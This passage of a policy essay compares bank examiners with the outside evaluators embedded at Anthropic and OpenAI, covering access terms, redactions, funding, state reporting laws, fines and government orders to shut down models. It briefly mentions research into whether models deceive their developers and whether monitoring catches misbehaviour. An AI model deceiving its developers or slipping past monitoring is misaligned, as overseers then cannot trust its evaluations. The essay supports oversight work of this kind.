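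No automatic rule made up for the delay, because the bank's ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets was about 12%, far above the level at which restrictions start. The rules did not count about $15 billion of losses, nearly as much as the bank's equity, on bonds it intended to hold to maturity. Intervention therefore depended on the examiners' willingness to act on their own judgement.

US regulators have since adopted policies that again make it harder for examiners to criticise banks and to escalate that criticism. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked them to scrap those policies, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

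A seven-month delay would do even more harm in AI, where a developer might release two major models in that time. An AI examiner's findings would need deadlines. For example, a developer could have 30 days to fix a serious flaw in a test, and the safeguards for the next threshold would apply if it didn't.

### When a bank would rather not know

Examiners who see everything can also discourage a bank from measuring its risks well. In *Regulating a Model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) give an example in which a regulator who could look at all of a bank's models at no cost does better by not looking.

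A bank owes $1 and has $1 in cash, plus some other assets. It can spend the cash on a project that pays $2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The economy is in one of four equally likely states, which affect both the project and the other assets.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Value of other assets | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
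| Project's average profit | −$0.80 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | $0.60 |
| Average loss passed to lenders | $0.63 | $0.42 | $0.12 | $0 |
| Owners' average gain | −$0.17 | $0.22 | −$0.08 | $0.60 |

In state 2, the project fails 60% of the time. When it fails, the bank has only $0.30 to repay its $1 debt, so its lenders lose $0.70. Their average loss in state 2 is $0.42. The project loses $0.20 on average, but the owners gain $0.22 because the lenders bear the $0.42 loss. The owners therefore want to invest in states 2 and 4, while the regulator, who also counts the lenders' losses, wants the bank to invest only in state 4.

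Nobody knows the state unless the bank builds a model. A detailed model identifies the state exactly, while a crude one shows only whether it is state 1. If the crude model rules out state 1, the regulator allows the project, because the project's average profit over the other three states is about $0.07. Without a model, the regulator would forbid the project.

| What the regulator sees | Models the bank builds | States in which it invests | Owners' gain | Total gain |
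|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Detailed | 4 | 15 cents | 15 cents |
| Everything | Crude | 2, 3 and 4 | 18.5 cents | 5 cents |
| Only the crude model | Both | 2 and 4 | 20.5 cents | 10 cents |

A bank that must reveal everything builds only the crude model, because its owners gain 18.5 cents from it, compared with 15 from the detailed one. It then invests in state 3 by mistake. If the bank can keep the detailed model private, it avoids that investment, and the total gain doubles from 5 cents to 10.

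The result reverses if the bank owes $0.80 instead of $1. In state 3 its other assets now cover the whole debt, so the owners bear the full $0.20 loss. Under full monitoring, the detailed model still earns the owners 15 cents, but the crude one now earns them only 12.5 cents. So the bank builds the detailed model and shows it to the regulator, and the total gain is 15 cents, the highest possible.

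In the general version of the theory, full monitoring is best when the bank gains a lot from good information, because it will then produce the information anyway. Full monitoring is also best when the bank gains very little, because the regulator could get the bank to produce information only by hardly ever looking at it, and so would learn almost nothing. In between, the regulator should look only some of the time.

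### Whether the theory fits AI developers

An AI developer needs to measure some abilities well for its own business. It sells models that write code and uses them in its research, so it would lose money if it did not know how well they worked. For these abilities, the theory supports giving examiners full access, because the developer is unlikely to stop measuring them.

The developer has no such reason to measure precisely how much its model helps with biological weapons. If every result can trigger expensive safeguards, the developer may prefer a few crude tests to a long laboratory trial. Hiding the results from examiners would not change this much, because the developer would still have little reason to run the trial.

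Two of the theory's assumptions also fit AI badly. Leitner and Yilmaz assume that the regulator cannot tell a bank which models to build, but an AI regulator could require a minimum set of tests or have someone else run them. They also assume that a bank with no information may not invest. A developer with no evidence that its model is dangerous can usually release it, so it has a stronger reason to stay ignorant than the bank in the example. Presuming that the model has crossed the threshold would remove the advantage of staying ignorant.

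Leitner and Yilmaz find that banks produce more information when good public models already exist, because staying ignorant is then less attractive. Good independent tests of AI models might have a similar effect. A developer would gain less from avoiding a test if an outside team would publish the result anyway.

Access could still make staff more guarded. If outside reviewers read every internal message, a researcher who suspects a test was too easy might mention it only in conversation. That is a reason to protect employees who report problems, but a weak reason to keep reviewers out, because then nobody outside the developer could check what its staff were saying.

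### METR's staff at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and cited embedded bank supervisors as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started work under these terms.

Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a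 redaction was justified.

These terms seem stronger than those for the first large report METR published afterwards, its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind those conclusions, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

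METR partly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A bank supervisor could correct a capital ratio that an examiner disputed in this way, whereas METR can only publish its opinion.

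The same is true of the outside reviews of risk reports under Anthropic's policy. The company still makes the decision about a threshold, even if a reviewer finds the company's evidence inadequate.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and considers METR's staff too few and too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

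Gyges is right about authority, but the reviews still have some value. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence more than once, and Anthropic would attract attention if it ended the arrangement after a bad report. That protects the reviews only to the extent that Anthropic cares about the attention, which could change if a competitor were about to overtake it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

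Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings; and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave.

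OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a few models and selected tests, and acknowledges that this is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff for the project and decides whether they can see anything more.

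Employees are among the best sources of information about a test, because they know what the team tried and what it left out. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

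*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might say that testers stopped early because the model was close to a threshold. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo cannot publish what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

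Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear its complaints about access. This is useful because the committee can learn about a problem before the public does, but the committee is still part of the organisation that controls OpenAI.

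| | Bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on site | All year at the largest banks | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Any record or employee | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Agreed models, records and employees | A few models and selected tests |
| Public report | Rarely | Yes, with narrow redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, but only on released models and with redactions |
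| Can change the firm's finding | Yes, through the supervisor | No | No | No |

Bank examiners can force a bank to act, though they usually say nothing in public. AI evaluators have no such power over developers, but they can tell the public what they find. Publicity works best when readers can see the evidence, so redactions weaken an AI evaluator's influence more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner's.

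The OpenAI agreements also do little to check threshold findings. They mostly concern how models behave in training and internal use, and whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch misbehaviour. None of the four organisations is responsible for deciding whether OpenAI's next model is High in biology or Critical in cybersecurity.

METR came closer to that task in June, when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol against OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI gave METR a version of the model without the usual safeguards, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

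### Who pays the examiner

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. By contrast, Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

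Banks also pay fees to their supervisors, including the ECB and the OCC, but a bank cannot switch to a more lenient examiner or stop paying after a critical report. An AI developer can let an evaluator's contract expire. A compulsory fee on all large developers, with a public body choosing the evaluators, would maintain the funding and remove most of the pressure on evaluators to be lenient.

Unpaid evaluators can also depend on a developer for access. If Transluce's next project needs broader access, the details of which OpenAI has not yet agreed, Transluce has some reason not to annoy the company now. A legal right of access would help with that problem in a way that a different source of funding would not.

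### Reporting and audit laws

American state laws mostly require developers to disclose information. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents.

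Incident reports help a regulator check a developer's past claims, but they arrive after something has gone wrong. If a developer wrongly finds its model below a threshold and no incident follows, it has nothing to report. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably cover a developer that chose the most convenient of several defensible methods.

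Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, which no other state required when the law passed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit could find missing records or tests that a developer promised but never ran. It is a poor way to correct a finding about a single model, because the developer may have released several newer models by the time the auditor arrives.

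In Europe, developers that sign the code of practice agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They also agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The exception for developers that cannot find evaluators is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help create more.

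### Fines and revenue

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year, so the company takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. For a developer with revenue of $500 million a year, a $1 million fine would equal about 17 hours of revenue.

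Suppose testing a model properly would delay its release by two weeks and cost the developer $50 million. If skipping the tests carries a 20% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $200,000, or 0.4% of what the developer saves by skipping them. The developer may still run the tests because it fears lawsuits, bad publicity or a disaster, but the fine adds almost nothing to those reasons.

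The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% would be about $1.5 billion. In the same example, even a 5% chance of that fine would cost the developer $75 million on average, more than it saved by skipping the tests.

Large fines also have a drawback, because a regulator often cannot tell an honest mistake from a convenient one. If it punished developers heavily for every finding that proved wrong, they might test less and write less down, as the bank in Leitner and Yilmaz's example built a cruder model. It would be better to reserve the heaviest fines for conduct that an examiner can establish from records, such as skipping a required test, deleting results or misleading a reviewer. A developer whose finding was merely wrong could face a larger safety margin on its next model.

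### Who can overrule a developer

No evaluator working with Anthropic or OpenAI can overrule a threshold finding, and the disclosure rules in California and New York do not give regulators that power. But governments have more power than this suggests.

In June 2026 Anthropic shut down two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after a US government order. The government cited a risk that users could get around the models' safeguards, which Anthropic considered minimal, according to *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026). *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) reports that by July 1 Anthropic was restoring Fable 5 with extra safeguards. Requests that trigger Fable 5's security controls now go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

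SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, a critical commentary, says that before the suspension ended, a government agency reviewed and approved the sensitivity of the model's cybersecurity filters. Anthropic had set those filters voluntarily and could have loosened them at any time. If this account is right, the agency did something close to approving a bank's model.

The case shows that a government can override a developer's view of its own risks within days. But the dispute was about whether the safeguards worked, not whether the model had reached a capability threshold, and it was settled by negotiation over particular models. A bank knows in advance that a ratio below 8% will bring restrictions, whereas a developer that cannot tell what will lead to a shutdown has less reason to improve its measurements and may have more reason to keep quiet about a bad result.

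The EU's AI Act comes closest to creating an examiner's powers. It lets the European Commission demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, and test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. If the tests give the Commission serious and well-founded concerns about systemic risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. The Act made these powers enforceable from August 2026.

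The Commission could therefore act against a model even if its developer had found it to be below every threshold. It would not formally change that finding, because the thresholds in a safety framework are the developer's own, but it could impose the safeguards that crossing a threshold would have triggered. The Commission would need staff who can test a frontier model as well as the developer can, and who can finish before the next model replaces it.
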